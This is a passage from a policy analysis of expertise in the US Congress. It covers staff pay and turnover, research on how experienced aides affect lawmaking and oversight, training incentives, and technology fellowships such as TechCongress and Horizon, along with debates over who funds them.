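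Turnover improved far less, and most of the 2021 jump in LegiStorm's index remained in 2023. It is also unclear from the index whether higher pay caused even that small improvement. Hetrick blames the 2021 departures on the pandemic and the 6 January attack on the Capitol. Turnover would probably have fallen somewhat even without a pay rise, as those shocks faded and the Biden administration filled its jobs. The minimum salary was also in force for only the last four months of 2022, the year with the larger improvement.

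The index is poorly suited to this test anyway. It weights departures by salary, so it is least affected when the people who gained most from the 2022 measures decide to stay.

A comparison of the parties suggests, though only weakly, that pay does not have a strong effect on turnover. Democratic offices spent about $95,000 more on average than Republican ones in fiscal 2022, according to Roll Call's *As budget cuts loom, group warns of effects on House staff pay* (2023). Their turnover that year was still 8 percent higher, but more Democratic members were retiring, which alone would have pushed turnover up. In 2023 the median Democratic aide earned $3,700 more than the median Republican aide, and the two parties lost staff at the same rate.

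Roll Call also reported that nearly two in five House offices spent none of their budget increase. Some members are proud of returning unspent money to the Treasury. A better test might be to compare turnover before and after 2022 in offices that spent the increase on salaries and offices that left it unspent. Members who return money may also manage their staff differently, so the comparison would need to follow each office over several years.

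Other attempts to improve conditions have made less progress. Staff began organising a union in 2022. At least 165 members backed a resolution to allow it, but Republican leaders blocked the effort after winning the House (Roll Call's *Can knowledge be power?*). A House committee on modernising Congress recommended voluntary pay bands, with an average and a minimum for each post. Steny Hoyer, then the Democratic majority leader, supported a minimum salary but told Wilkins that setting common rules was hard because "you've got 435 different small businesses essentially".

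### Which staff the measures reached

The $45,000 minimum did not directly raise pay for experienced policy staff, who already earned more. The lowest-paid committee professional in CRS's 2021 sample made $67,167. The minimum now matters little even for junior staff. It is still $45,000, though it would have to be about $51,000 to match its 2022 value. The lowest-paid of the 45 staff assistants in the 2025 sample earned $46,497.

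Raising the maximum salary helped a small group of top staff but not ordinary committee professionals. In 2024, at least half of the 26 committee staff directors in the CRS sample earned exactly the maximum, then $212,100. The best-paid of the 37 committee professionals in the 2025 sample earned $185,000, about $40,000 below that year's limit.

The bigger office budgets did raise pay for policy staff who work for individual members. Median pay for legislative assistants rose by 11 percent after inflation in 2022, from about $72,200 to $80,000. It has hardly changed since, and Awan notes that office budgets have been flat since 2023.

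Committees have separate budgets, so they did not receive the 21 percent increase. Their professional staff still got a real raise of about 9 percent in 2022, but inflation had erased it by 2025. Of the three measures, only the higher maximum applied to them, and few could reach it.

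## What does staff experience add, and who pays to build it?

Paying experienced staff to stay makes sense only if they do something for Congress that newer staff can't. There is decent evidence that they help members pass bills, although some members benefit much more than others. Their value to oversight is harder to measure. The office that trains an aide may not be the one that benefits, which affects what expertise Congress ends up with.

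### Experience and passing bills

Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues (2018), in *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking*, studied House members' personal offices using staff records from 1994 to 2013. For each office, they added up the years its policy aides had worked anywhere in Congress. The average total was about 12 years across five or six aides, or roughly two years each.

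They compared this total with the member's Legislative Effectiveness Score, which measures how far a member's own bills get in each two-year Congress. The score counts how many bills the member introduced and how many of those received action in committee, went further, passed the House and became law. Major bills count more than minor ones, and commemorative bills count least. The average score is always 1, and an extra point equals roughly one more major bill steered into law.

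The table gives the estimated change in a member's score when staff have five more years of experience. The first column of results adds those years to the office's total, and the second adds them to its longest-serving policy aide.

| Members | Five more years in total | Five more years for the longest-serving aide |
|---|---|---|
| All members | +3% (not significant) | +17% |
| Committee chairs | +14% | +36% |
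| Members who are not chairs | +2% (not significant) | +14% |
| First-term members | +11% | not estimated |

The total made little difference for most members. Committee chairs gained because they decide which bills their committee considers, and becoming a chair roughly quadruples a member's score. A chair's aide therefore works on bills that have a real chance of passing. Most other members' bills never get out of committee, even when a skilled aide drafted them.

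New members gained because an experienced aide knows the procedures and people they don't yet know, but few of them have such an aide. First-term members' policy staff had 6.4 years of experience in total, against 13.3 for other members' staff. The benefit was about as large in a member's second term but faded after that. Crosson and colleagues suggest that members may have learned enough by then to need less help, or that many aides leave Congress before their experience starts to help.

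The longest-serving aide's experience seems to matter more than the staff's total experience, but the table exaggerates the gap because five years is a big difference on the first measure and a modest one on the second. For an increase of one standard deviation in each measure, the average member's gain is about 10 percent for the longest-serving aide and 4 percent for the total. Offices that spent more on policy staff, or had more of them, did no better. The researchers conclude that Congress should try to keep its most experienced aides instead of raising pay or adding staff across the board. In 2013 and 2014, just under a quarter of members had a policy aide with at least ten years' experience.

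The score excludes amendments and behind-the-scenes work on other members' bills, and it doesn't measure whether a law was any good. The study measures staff experience in years worked in Congress, so an aide with 12 years on farm policy counts the same as one with 12 years on encryption. The study is therefore mostly evidence about the value of knowing how to get something done in Congress.

### Does experience cause the success?

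Members who care about passing laws may hire and keep better staff. To account for this, Crosson and colleagues compared each member with themselves in other years, when their staff had more or less experience. This removes any difference between members that stays constant, such as ambition or talent. They say that it "fully counters" the objection, but that is too strong, because it does not remove differences that change over time.

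The method can't control for differences that change over time. A member who is about to push a big bill may hire an experienced aide to run it. Aides may also be more likely to stay in offices that get bills passed, since those are probably more satisfying places to work.

Another problem with the result for chairs is that much of it comes from comparing how far different members' scores rose when they became chairs. A member who takes over a committee with a lot of important legislation will see a bigger rise than one who takes over a quiet committee, and may also attract more experienced aides. The sample includes only 161 cases of a member chairing a committee for a two-year term, and it has no data on committee staff, who do most of the drafting. If chairs with experienced personal aides also have experienced committee staff, some of the effect attributed to the aides is due to the committee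 staff.

The first-term result doesn't use the same-member comparison, since each member has only one first term. Hiring an experienced aide may be a sign that a new member was already well prepared. One of the paper's examples has this weakness. Matt Salmon of Arizona, counted as a freshman in 2013, had an aide with over a dozen years' experience and scored twice the freshman average, but he had already served three terms in the House, from 1995 to 2001.

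Nearly all of these biases would make experience look more useful than it is. The small effect of total experience for ordinary members is therefore the safest finding, and the 36 percent gain for chairs is the one most likely to shrink under a better test. Crosson and colleagues do cite some evidence of a real effect from Montgomery and Nyhan (2017), who found that members who exchange staff have similar records of effectiveness. Randomly assigning veteran aides to members would provide stronger evidence, but such an experiment is unlikely.

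### What expert staff did in the antitrust investigation

The House antitrust subcommittee's investigation of Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook would add almost nothing to a member's Legislative Effectiveness Score, because the score measures lawmaking and the investigation was oversight. The House Judiciary Committee's *Investigation of Competition in Digital Markets* (2020) shows how the staff turned about 1.29 million documents and more than 240 interviews into findings over 16 months.

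One finding was that Facebook competed more with its own products, such as Instagram, than with any other company. The documents Facebook handed over included an October 2018 memo that one of its senior data scientists had written for Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. It described very strong network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join it, and tipping points after which one company tends to win the whole market. A former Instagram employee who had helped prepare the memo then told the staff in an interview that it had guided Facebook's growth strategy, and that Zuckerberg had not wanted Instagram to compete with Facebook. To reach this finding, someone had to pick out an economist's memo as important from more than a million documents, and know whom to ask about it.

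The staff also examined the antitrust agencies. The four companies had bought more than 500 others since 1998, and the agencies had not blocked any of the purchases. Of Facebook's nearly 100 acquisitions, the Federal Trade Commission had investigated only one in depth. The report recommended making large companies prove that a merger would not reduce competition, instead of making the government prove that it would.

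The team was small. Besides the senior staff of the full committee, the report lists nine subcommittee staff, two of them lawyers on detail, and 14 legal fellows. Sixteen of these 23 staff and fellows were there temporarily. Lina Khan, one of the counsels, had made her name with a 2017 article about Amazon and antitrust law, and Lenhart, the only technologist, started working in Congress during the investigation. They were useful for the knowledge of the subject they brought from outside rather than for long service in Congress, and more experienced committee staff knew how to run an investigation.

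Even this team had trouble with time and politics. The companies withheld some documents, including ones they had already given to the antitrust agencies. The committee believed it could demand them but decided too little of the two-year Congress remained to do so. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, and The Hill's *Congressional antitrust report rips tech firms for stifling competition* described several delays and a "rocky effort to secure bipartisan support".

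Some of the subcommittee's expertise soon left Congress. In June 2021, eight months after the report came out, Khan became chair of the Federal Trade Commission, where she could act on the report's criticisms of the agency.

### Finding the right outside experts

Congress can also get expertise by inviting witnesses to hearings, and choosing them well takes staff work. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You (2023) sorted the 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018 by the organisation they represented. About a quarter were agency officials, 9 percent came from companies and 8 percent from universities or think tanks. The number of witnesses has fallen to about a fifth of its late-1970s peak.

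To see who gave the most analytical testimony, the researchers counted words associated with reasoning and evidence in House transcripts. Among witnesses, agency officials and researchers used the largest share of such words, and private citizens and religious groups the smallest. In a typical testimony of 1,900 words, agency officials used about 32 more of these words than private citizens did. This is a rough measure, since a witness can use analytical vocabulary and still be wrong, but the ranking is plausible.

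Committees invited more officials, researchers and companies when they were exploring a subject without a bill. Once there was a bill, they turned more to unions, trade associations and membership groups, who could tell them how people would react to it. When the president's party did not control the House, the share of witnesses who were agency officials fell by 2.6 percentage points, mostly in subjects the president had emphasised, and the share from universities and think tanks rose by about two. If this pattern holds, House committees will hear less from agencies from January 2027, when Democrats take over the House under a Republican president, and their staff will have to find more of the expertise elsewhere.

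In 1995 Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, a support agency that had written reports on science and technology for committees. Ban and colleagues tested whether committees made up for the loss by inviting more scientists to testify. They compared the House Science Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which had relied on the office most, with other House committees. The two groups had followed similar trends before the closure. Afterwards, the share of witnesses from universities and think tanks in the two committees fell relative to the rest by at least 24 percent of its earlier level, from about one witness in 14 to one in 18. The drop lasted until at least 2000.

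The likely explanation is that a committee needs people who know a field to find the right experts and prepare for their testimony. The office's staff had done some of this work, and the committees had just lost many of their own staff too. The study can't show how much the staff cuts mattered, because every committee lost staff in 1995 and the comparison cancels out anything that affected them all equally. It also relies on only two committees, and both had new Republican chairs who may have wanted different witnesses.

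### Why members spend less on policy staff

Despite the benefits of staff experience, House members have devoted a smaller share of their budgets to policy work. *Partisan Competition and the Decline in Legislative Capacity among Congressional Offices* (Crosson, Furnas and colleagues, 2021) found that the median office spent 27.1 percent of its allowance on policy staff in 1995–96 and 18.3 percent in 2013–14. When Congress cut office budgets after 2010, members cut policy staff and largely protected the staff who handle publicity and constituents' problems.

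The researchers attribute the shift to close competition for control of the House. Party leaders now make more of the policy decisions, which leaves ordinary members with less use for policy experts, while holding every seat has become more important. Republican hostility to government can't be the main reason, since offices of both parties made the same shift, as did individual members over their careers. The researchers' explanation fits the evidence on bills. If more policy staff and total experience do little for the average member's own bills, it makes sense for that member to spend the money elsewhere, even if Congress as a whole ends up knowing less.

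### Skills that other employers want

Whether anyone pays to train an aide depends on who will benefit from the skill. Economists since Gary Becker in 1962 have distinguished general skills such as typing, which many employers value, from firm-specific skills, which are useful mainly to the current employer. Knowledge of the House ethics rules is almost specific to Congress.

Suppose a course would make an aide worth $10,000 a year more to a member. If law firms also value what the course teaches, the member has to raise the aide's pay by about $10,000 to stop the aide from leaving. The aide then gets most of the benefit and has a reason to take the course in the evenings, while the member has little reason to pay for it. If no one outside Congress values the skill, the member can keep the benefit without raising pay, because the aide can't use the skill to get a better offer. The aide then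 has no reason to give up evenings for the course, so the member must contribute something, perhaps two days off from other work.

Fong and colleagues put this into a simple model. Training raises the aide's value to Congress by 1 and costs the aide c in time and effort. The letter Δ is the share of that value that disappears if the aide leaves Congress, so Δ is 0 for a fully general skill and 1 for a fully specific one. The smallest subsidy that will persuade the aide to take the training is

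r = c + Δ − 1,

or nothing if the result is negative. If the training costs 0.4 and Δ is 0.2, the aide will take it without help. If Δ is 0.9, the aide needs a subsidy of 0.3, or three-quarters of the cost.

An office recovers the money it spends on training an aide only if the aide stays, so its expected return falls as it becomes more likely that the member will leave office and the aide will have to leave Congress. If a skill is useful only in Congress, offices should send fewer staff for training when the member is about to leave. If the skill is also useful elsewhere, aides who are about to lose their jobs should want training at least as much as before, and perhaps more.

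### Who went to oversight training

Fong and colleagues tested this with one skill, overseeing the executive branch. Three nonprofit groups, the Project on Government Oversight, the Levin Center and the Lugar Center, gave them records of free courses held for congressional staff from 2011 to 2021. The courses included monthly seminars of about an hour, on subjects such as working with whistleblowers, and two-day bootcamps on running an investigation, from interviewing witnesses to writing the report. Demand for the bootcamps was high. The August 2021 session drew 127 applicants, and 27 people attended.

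The researchers counted how many people each member's office sent to each session and compared sessions in the member's final term with earlier ones. A final term is uncertain for staff, since a member's defeat cuts the share of staff still working in Congress a year later from 68 to 30 percent. By a rough calculation, offices whose member was staying sent 36 percent more staff than those whose member was in a final term.

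The more careful comparison, which accounts for differences between members and between sessions, found a larger gap. The average office sent one person for every 40 sessions, or 0.025 per session, and the final term lowered that rate by 0.015. But this analysis seems to leave out most committee staff, who made up 83 percent of bootcamp attendees and do most of the oversight.

The drop is consistent with the skill being specific to Congress. But staff in a closing office also have fewer investigations to prepare for and are busy looking for work, which might have kept them away from a course on any subject. The study has no comparable records for a general skill, so it can't rule this out.

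The researchers also compared staff of the president's party with opposition staff. Agencies are among the few outside employers that value oversight skills, because they have to answer congressional investigators. A new administration gives nearly all its political jobs to its own party, so staff of that party should have more use for the training if they leave Congress. Their attendance fell by less in a member's final term, by 0.007 per session compared with 0.022 for opposition staff. The difference is only weakly significant, and in the main version of the test it could easily be chance (p = 0.14).

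There were a few other signs that members' offices bear part of the burden by giving up staff time. On at least two occasions a chief of staff stopped an aide from attending. House staff attended somewhat more often during breaks, when offices can spare them more easily, but Senate staff did not.

Staff who showed an interest in the training also left Congress at a rate about 30 percent lower than those who did not, but this is weak evidence that the training itself keeps people there. Some applicants could not get a place, and those who attended stayed no longer than those who only applied. Bootcamp attendees left somewhat sooner. Fong and colleagues suspect that the applicants who did not attend found similar training elsewhere. It is at least as likely that the people who apply are those who plan a long career in Congress.

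### Cheap to train or easy to keep

If oversight skill is specific to Congress, Congress will have too little of it, because aides have little reason to invest in training that won't help them elsewhere, and members have little reason to train staff who may be gone after the next election. The nonprofits fill some of the gap, but their courses were already free, so they can't attract more aides by cutting the price. Fong and colleagues suggest holding training when offices are quiet, and warn against moving it to evenings and weekends, because aides would have to give up their own time. They also think committee jobs that survive a change of chair would encourage staff to learn.

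Aides' moves between offices give members another reason to spend too little on training. Skills specific to Congress are still useful in the next office, so a colleague may benefit from training that the first member paid for. This is a reason for the House or Senate to pay for it centrally.

Deep technical skill may pose the opposite problem, because staff who have it are harder to keep than to hire. This is an inference, since Fong and colleagues studied only oversight training. They suggest that knowledge of a policy subject might be general, and software security or machine learning is probably more general still, since thousands of employers pay for it. People will learn these skills at their own expense or at a company's, so Congress can hire someone who already has them. In the model, however, trained staff are more likely to quit than untrained ones when the skill raises their outside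 pay by more than Congress can afford to offer. Congress pays its legislative assistants far less than security analysts earn elsewhere.

Pay is not the only reason people stay. Some engineers will accept less money to influence a law, and a technology company would not rush to hire an aide whose knowledge comes from a year of reading about encryption. Lobbying firms may want that aide more for contacts than for expertise. The inference that higher pay elsewhere draws staff away is strongest for people with technical training and weaker for generalists who have learned enough to brief a member.

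If it is right, the same remedy won't work for both skills. Teaching a security engineer to write a document request is a good investment, because the lesson adds little to the engineer's outside pay. Teaching a promising young aide to program could help them leave. Attendance records from technical courses, such as AI briefings for staff, could test this. If technical skill is general, aides whose member is leaving should attend at least as often as other aides, and the aides who learn the most should leave Congress sooner.

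## Do fellowships leave lasting expertise in Congress?

Outside organisations pay scientists and engineers to work in congressional offices as fellows, usually for about a year. The office gets someone who already understands a field such as machine learning or genetics, without paying their salary. Most fellows leave when their funding ends. The best figures come from TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in Congress. About 27 percent of its fellows have gone on to regular congressional staff jobs.

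### From application to last day

TechCongress describes its selection process in *Application & Fellowship Resources*. Applicants write two essays and a policy memo. Reviewers read these without seeing names, interview candidates for 20 minutes and then 45, and check references, all in eight to ten weeks. Applicants need at least two years' experience or a recent graduate degree, but not government experience. In its early years TechCongress looked for science and engineering backgrounds. Khan writes in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that it has since taken journalists, geneticists and economists because technology policy now extends to fields such as housing and health care.

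TechCongress fellows spend their first three weeks taking classes on floor procedure, committee jurisdiction, memos and oversight letters, and visiting universities, advocacy groups and technology companies. They spend the next three weeks meeting offices that might host them. TechCongress makes introductions and gives advice, but the fellows do most of the searching. After that, each fellow reports to a senior aide and does much the same work as other staff, such as reading bills, meeting companies and advising colleagues. Halfway through the year, TechCongress starts preparing them to look for their next job.

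Early-career fellows in the next class will serve from January to October 2027. After six weeks of classes and interviews, and another month or two of learning how the office runs, they will have only about seven months for the work itself, and they will spend part of that job-hunting.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that specialises in AI and biotechnology, trains its fellows before the fellowship starts. Its 2027 fellows will study part-time from January to March while keeping their jobs, look for a host office in April and May, and start work in the summer. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) shares the work with other scientific societies. It runs the orientation in September, while a society such as the American Geophysical Union (AGU) chooses and pays its own fellow. A committee that includes former fellows makes the choice, according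 to AGU's *Review Process*.

### Three programmes compared

AAAS started its fellowships in 1973, and its program is the oldest of the three. *Extended Deadline for Journalism and Telecommunications*, from the American Political Science Association (APSA), dates that association's own congressional fellowship back more than 70 years. The figures below come mainly from AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026), TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship* and *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, and Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

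| | AAAS | TechCongress | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fellows | 1973 | 2016 | 2022 |
| Main funders | AAAS, scientific societies, Moore Foundation | Foundations, including Knight | Foundations and individual donors, including Good Ventures |
| Latest class | 148, of whom 38 in Congress | 15, all in Congress | 35, in Congress, agencies and think tanks |
| Length | One year | About 10 to 13 months | 12 months, renewable once |
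| Yearly pay | Varies by sponsor | $78,000 or $96,750 | $130,000, or $190,000 and up for senior fellows |
| Typical recruit | Scientist with a doctorate, or experienced engineer with a master's | Technologist new to government | AI or biotechnology specialist with three or more years' work or a doctorate |

Horizon's terms apply to fellows who can work in Congress. Its junior fellows work in think tanks for six months at a salary of $78,000 a year. All its fellows get another $17,000 towards benefits.

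Pay probably affects which fellows stay. A Horizon fellow on $130,000 who became a legislative assistant at the 2025 median of $80,110 would take a pay cut of almost 40 percent, while an early-career TechCongress fellow would get a small raise. Horizon can attract more experienced people, but few members' offices could match their fellowship pay. A committee professional's job would be a much easier move, since the median pay is about $129,500.

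Horizon is also less focused on Congress than its publicity might suggest. By late 2025 it had placed nine fellows with Republican congressional offices and six with Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. It had placed more than 80 fellows in total, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*. The 15 congressional placements may exclude committees, but most Horizon fellows have gone elsewhere.

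### How many stay

By December 2025, TechCongress had placed 130 fellows, and 35 of them (27 percent) had become full-time congressional staff, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers*. Khan's total of nearly 140 fellows includes the 15 who started in January 2026, which implies slightly fewer than 130 earlier fellows and a conversion rate of about 28 percent.

TechCongress describes the 35 as alumni "serving as staffers", but it reached that number by adding five new converts to a running total of 30, and some of the 35 have presumably left. There seems to be no published figure for how long converts stay, so any estimate has to rely on turnover among staff in general. If equal numbers converted each year from 2017 to 2025 and 13 percent of converts left Congress each year (the higher estimate for House members' offices in 2017), about 21 of the 35 would still have been there at the end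 of 2025. If a third left each year instead, which fits better with the 3.1-year average tenure in the Congressional Capacity Survey, only about 11 would. The real number could be higher, because TechCongress has grown from two fellows a year to 15, so many of the conversions are probably recent.

At least three of the five fellows who converted to staff jobs in 2025 face an upheaval within about a year of being hired, which will test whether they stay in Congress. Connor Sandagata went to work for Senator Cynthia Lummis and Dhruv Kathuria for Representative Jan Schakowsky, and neither member sought re-election in 2026. When a House member retires, most of the staff have usually left Congress by the end of the following year. Rahul Hebbar joined the House Foreign Affairs Committee, where he had been a fellow with the majority's staff, and the Republicans are about to lose that majority. The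 other two joined the Senate homeland security committee and the office of Representative John McGuire. The fellows' subjects, which include AI and export controls, should help them find other offices.

Horizon reports that over 90 percent of its alumni have moved into full-time policy and government jobs. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* gave an earlier figure of 100 percent. Neither figure shows how many fellows became congressional staff, because a job in the State Department counts as much as one on a Senate committee. TechCongress says that about a third of its fellows stay in government, a third join think tanks or civil society groups, and a third return to industry in jobs that involve more policy work. On Horizon's measure, TechCongress's figure would be between two-thirds and nearly 100 percent, depending on whether the industry jobs counted.

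AAAS says that many of its more than 4,000 alumni remain in policy work, but gives no figure. One would be useful because AAAS has more than twice as many fellows in Congress as TechCongress. If 27 percent of AAAS's fellows became congressional staff, the program would add about ten staff a year, compared with TechCongress's four.

Keeping fellows also depends on jobs being open when their terms end. A second Belfer Center report, from 2020, found that nonprofit programmes often have trouble raising money and that their structure makes it hard to match fellows with jobs afterwards. TechCongress said when it opened applications that it hoped to recruit 20 fellows for 2026, and it placed 15.

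### What the other fellows leave behind

Nearly three-quarters of TechCongress fellows do not become congressional staff, so much of their lasting value to Congress depends on what their offices retain after they leave. David Shorr, a consultant, studied fellows' daily work in *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (2018), an evaluation for TechCongress. He interviewed ten fellows and seven of the senior aides who had supervised them.

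Seven of the ten fellows had worked on letters from members to agencies or companies, six on hearings, five on meetings in the office and only two on bills. Letter writing is quicker to learn and can get results within a fellowship, while a bill may take years. One fellow worked on amendments to other people's bills because those had a better chance of passing.

Some of a fellow's work outlasts the fellowship. A letter to an agency usually brings a written reply, and the next aide can read both. One fellow spent much of the year commissioning studies from the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office, and other offices could keep using those studies. But a memo in a member's office may be lost when the member leaves, because the law that preserves committee records doesn't cover it. In 2026, 10 of the 15 TechCongress fellows were in members' offices, according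 to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*.

The fellows and supervisors whom Shorr interviewed thought fellows were especially valuable in private meetings with companies and lobbyists. A fellow who had built similar systems could tell whether a technical claim was true and ask better questions. The office can keep notes of the meeting, but it can't use them to judge another company's claim next year. It can keep only part of the value of a fellow's contacts. The fellow can leave a list of experts, and will often take calls after leaving, but a new aide may not know which expert to call about what.

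Fellows also fill gaps left by turnover. One had been in an office for two months when the colleague they worked with most closely left, and the office gave the fellow that person's job until it found a replacement. This helped the office cover the vacancy, but it also made the office depend on a newcomer for its knowledge of the subject.

Shorr's evaluation is more useful for learning what fellows do than how well they do it. He says it did not probe for weaknesses as an ordinary evaluation would, and suggestions about how TechCongress was run went into a separate, confidential report. Five of the ten fellows were only in their third month, so they could say little about what would last after they left. He did record some disagreement. One successful fellow, who had more policy experience than most, attributed that success more to being an activist than to being an engineer. Another worried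 about sounding confident on technical subjects outside their own field, which is a danger when an office treats one computer scientist as its expert on everything.

### Do fellows use science differently?

A fellow might also have a lasting effect by changing how an office uses evidence. *Science communication in Congress* (Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between substantive use of science, when it helps staff decide what to do, and strategic use, when staff want support for a position the member already holds. The researchers interviewed 58 aides in members' offices who covered energy, natural resources and science, and surveyed 68 science and engineering fellows who had finished their year between 2015 and 2019.

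Aides found it harder to use science to make decisions than to support existing positions. They lacked time, contacts and access to research, and the research they did find was often in a form that was hard to use. Fellows reported fewer of these obstacles but otherwise used science in largely the same ways as the staff around them.

This makes sense if the member's needs determine how an office uses evidence. A climate scientist working for a senator who has already decided how to vote on a climate bill will mostly look for support for that vote, as any other aide would, but will find better support faster. When the scientist leaves, the next aide will face the same obstacles as before, unless someone has learned where to look and how to read the papers.

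The comparison is imperfect because the researchers interviewed aides but surveyed fellows, and people may admit to different things in an interview. Fellows may also be reluctant to say that a year in Congress left them using science as selectively as everyone else, in which case the two groups would be even more alike than the results suggest. Akerlof was a congressional fellow in 2016–17, according to AGU's *AGU Congressional Science Fellow*, so she knew the work at first hand but was not a detached observer.

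### Passing the subject on

The best evidence that fellowships can leave lasting expertise comes from offices that hired a fellow and later took another. Senators Ron Wyden and Brian Schatz hired their TechCongress fellows from the 2017 class, and both had a new fellow in 2026. House Foreign Affairs hired Hebbar in 2025 to work on export controls, among other things, and took another fellow for the same subject in 2026. This could work well, because the former fellow can explain what the committee has tried and the new one can bring fresher technical knowledge. One of the supervisors Shorr interviewed had also started as a fellow.

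Repeat hosting can also be a bad sign. Senator Mike Rounds had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity in 2023 and a TechCongress fellow working on AI in 2026. He may value expertise enough to keep asking for it, or his office may have found that it can get an AI specialist without paying for one. The placement lists don't show which is true. Finding out would require checking whether offices that host fellows later create permanent technology posts more often than similar offices that don't.

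### Who pays for Congress's AI advisers?

When a congressional office doesn't pay for its expert, it depends on an outside funder that has its own reasons for paying. This became a public argument about Horizon in October 2023, when Politico published Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had set aside nearly $3 million for Horizon's first fellows. Three senators leading work on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth fellow, in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, had come directly from OpenAI.

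Some critics thought Open Philanthropy's money was distorting Congress's agenda. The organization had long worried that future AI might threaten human survival, and Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that lawmakers would neglect present harms such as bias and loss of privacy. She also thought that requiring companies to get a licence to build advanced AI, an idea Blumenthal supported, would protect the leading companies.

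Others objected to the financial links. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, which trains congressional staff in investigations, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and wanted fellows kept away from issues in which their funders have specific policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

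Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the programme did not pursue policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk and did not steer fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the foundation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing them. He also argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than smaller companies. Several host offices said their senators made the decisions. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy.

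Zwetsloot's denial of screening needs qualifying for the early period. In an August 2022 document about the fellowship, Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, though it also said that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Even so, Bordelon showed that fellows worked in offices where they could influence AI bills, but not that any office had changed its position because of a fellow.

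The Washington Examiner's criticism two years later has the same gap. Senator Jim Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow and introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority for the most advanced chips over buyers in some foreign countries. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Many security hawks who had never met a Horizon fellow also wanted tighter controls on chips for China. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows held a wide range of views and that some were sceptical of export controls.

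Funders can influence Congress without telling anyone what to think. A foundation that pays for experts in AI and biosecurity makes it cheaper for an office to work on those subjects than on pensions, for example. Every specialist fellowship has this effect on its own subject. The American Physical Society sends one member a year to Congress (Cooper 2025, *Now Open*), and physicists have an interest in the physics budget. Stretton's rule, strictly applied, might keep that fellow off science funding, one of the subjects where a physicist would be most useful.

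Skaggs's proposal would cost offices much less, but disclosure would not always identify the original donors. Tax filings show $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024, including $11.8 million from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's other foundation, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money for donors whom the filings don't have to name. Horizon says it takes no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs, a directory of donors. That policy excludes donations from AI companies but allows them from individual shareholders.

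### What the rules cover

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies. TechCongress requires its fellows to sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest, including through the financial interests of their partners or dependants. It tells them to follow the rules for House and Senate employees, including the code of conduct, limits on gifts, and restrictions on payment for speeches and articles. Some may have to file a financial disclosure.

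The rules that TechCongress lists mainly cover people who might profit personally from their position, such as a fellow who owned shares in an AI company while working on AI licensing. They are much less suited to the complaint about Horizon, which was that a funder might get the laws it wanted through a fellow who gained nothing and broke no rule.

Other organisations are open about their policy goals. In January 2026 the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which promotes Bitcoin in Washington, placed four fellows with Representatives Ritchie Torres and Nick Begich and Senators Cynthia Lummis and Jim Justice. Bitcoin Policy Institute's *BPI's Inaugural Cohort of Congressional Fellows* presents them as experts who can help offices as digital asset legislation advances. Lummis and Begich had already introduced bills for the government to buy Bitcoin. The fellowship may therefore have less effect on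 what these members think than on how much they can get done, as an extra aide would. ReNew Democracy Foundation's *The Application Is Now Open for the 2026 Fellowship* advertised nine-month places specifically in centre-left House offices.

These fellowships are easier to judge than Horizon's in one respect, because everyone knows what the sponsor wants. The case for restricting them is also stronger. An office that takes a Bitcoin group's fellow to work on Bitcoin law has let an interested party pay for its staff, and may have no one else who understands the subject well enough to disagree.

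### Hiring them directly

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks outside fellowships do more good than harm, especially when they persuade technical people to stay in government. But in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* he asked why Congress relies on the private sector when it "can just hire it itself". Zwetsloot similarly told Politico that he hoped programmes like Horizon's would one day no longer be necessary.

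AAAS and TechCongress had 53 fellows in Congress in their latest classes. If Congress hired 53 experts itself at the median salary of a House committee professional, it would spend about $6.9 million a year before benefits, less than 1 percent of what the House gave members' offices in 2022. Congress would also choose the subjects, and the posts could last more than a year.

Turning down fellows without hiring anyone would leave offices more dependent on companies for expertise. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million and Meta $26 million, according to Transformer. Even if a fellow's funder has a stake in policy, the fellow works full-time for the office and answers to it, unlike a lobbyist.

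Another option is to teach people who already work in Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, trains mid-career staff in AI policy. Georgetown University's Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship is open to aides who work on policy, drafting or oversight, and the National Academies' Climate Crossroads Congressional Fellowship gives current staff nine months of training in climate science. These aides know how Congress works and will still have a job there when the training ends. They won't become as expert as an engineer with ten years' experience, but they may learn enough to recognize when they need to consult one.

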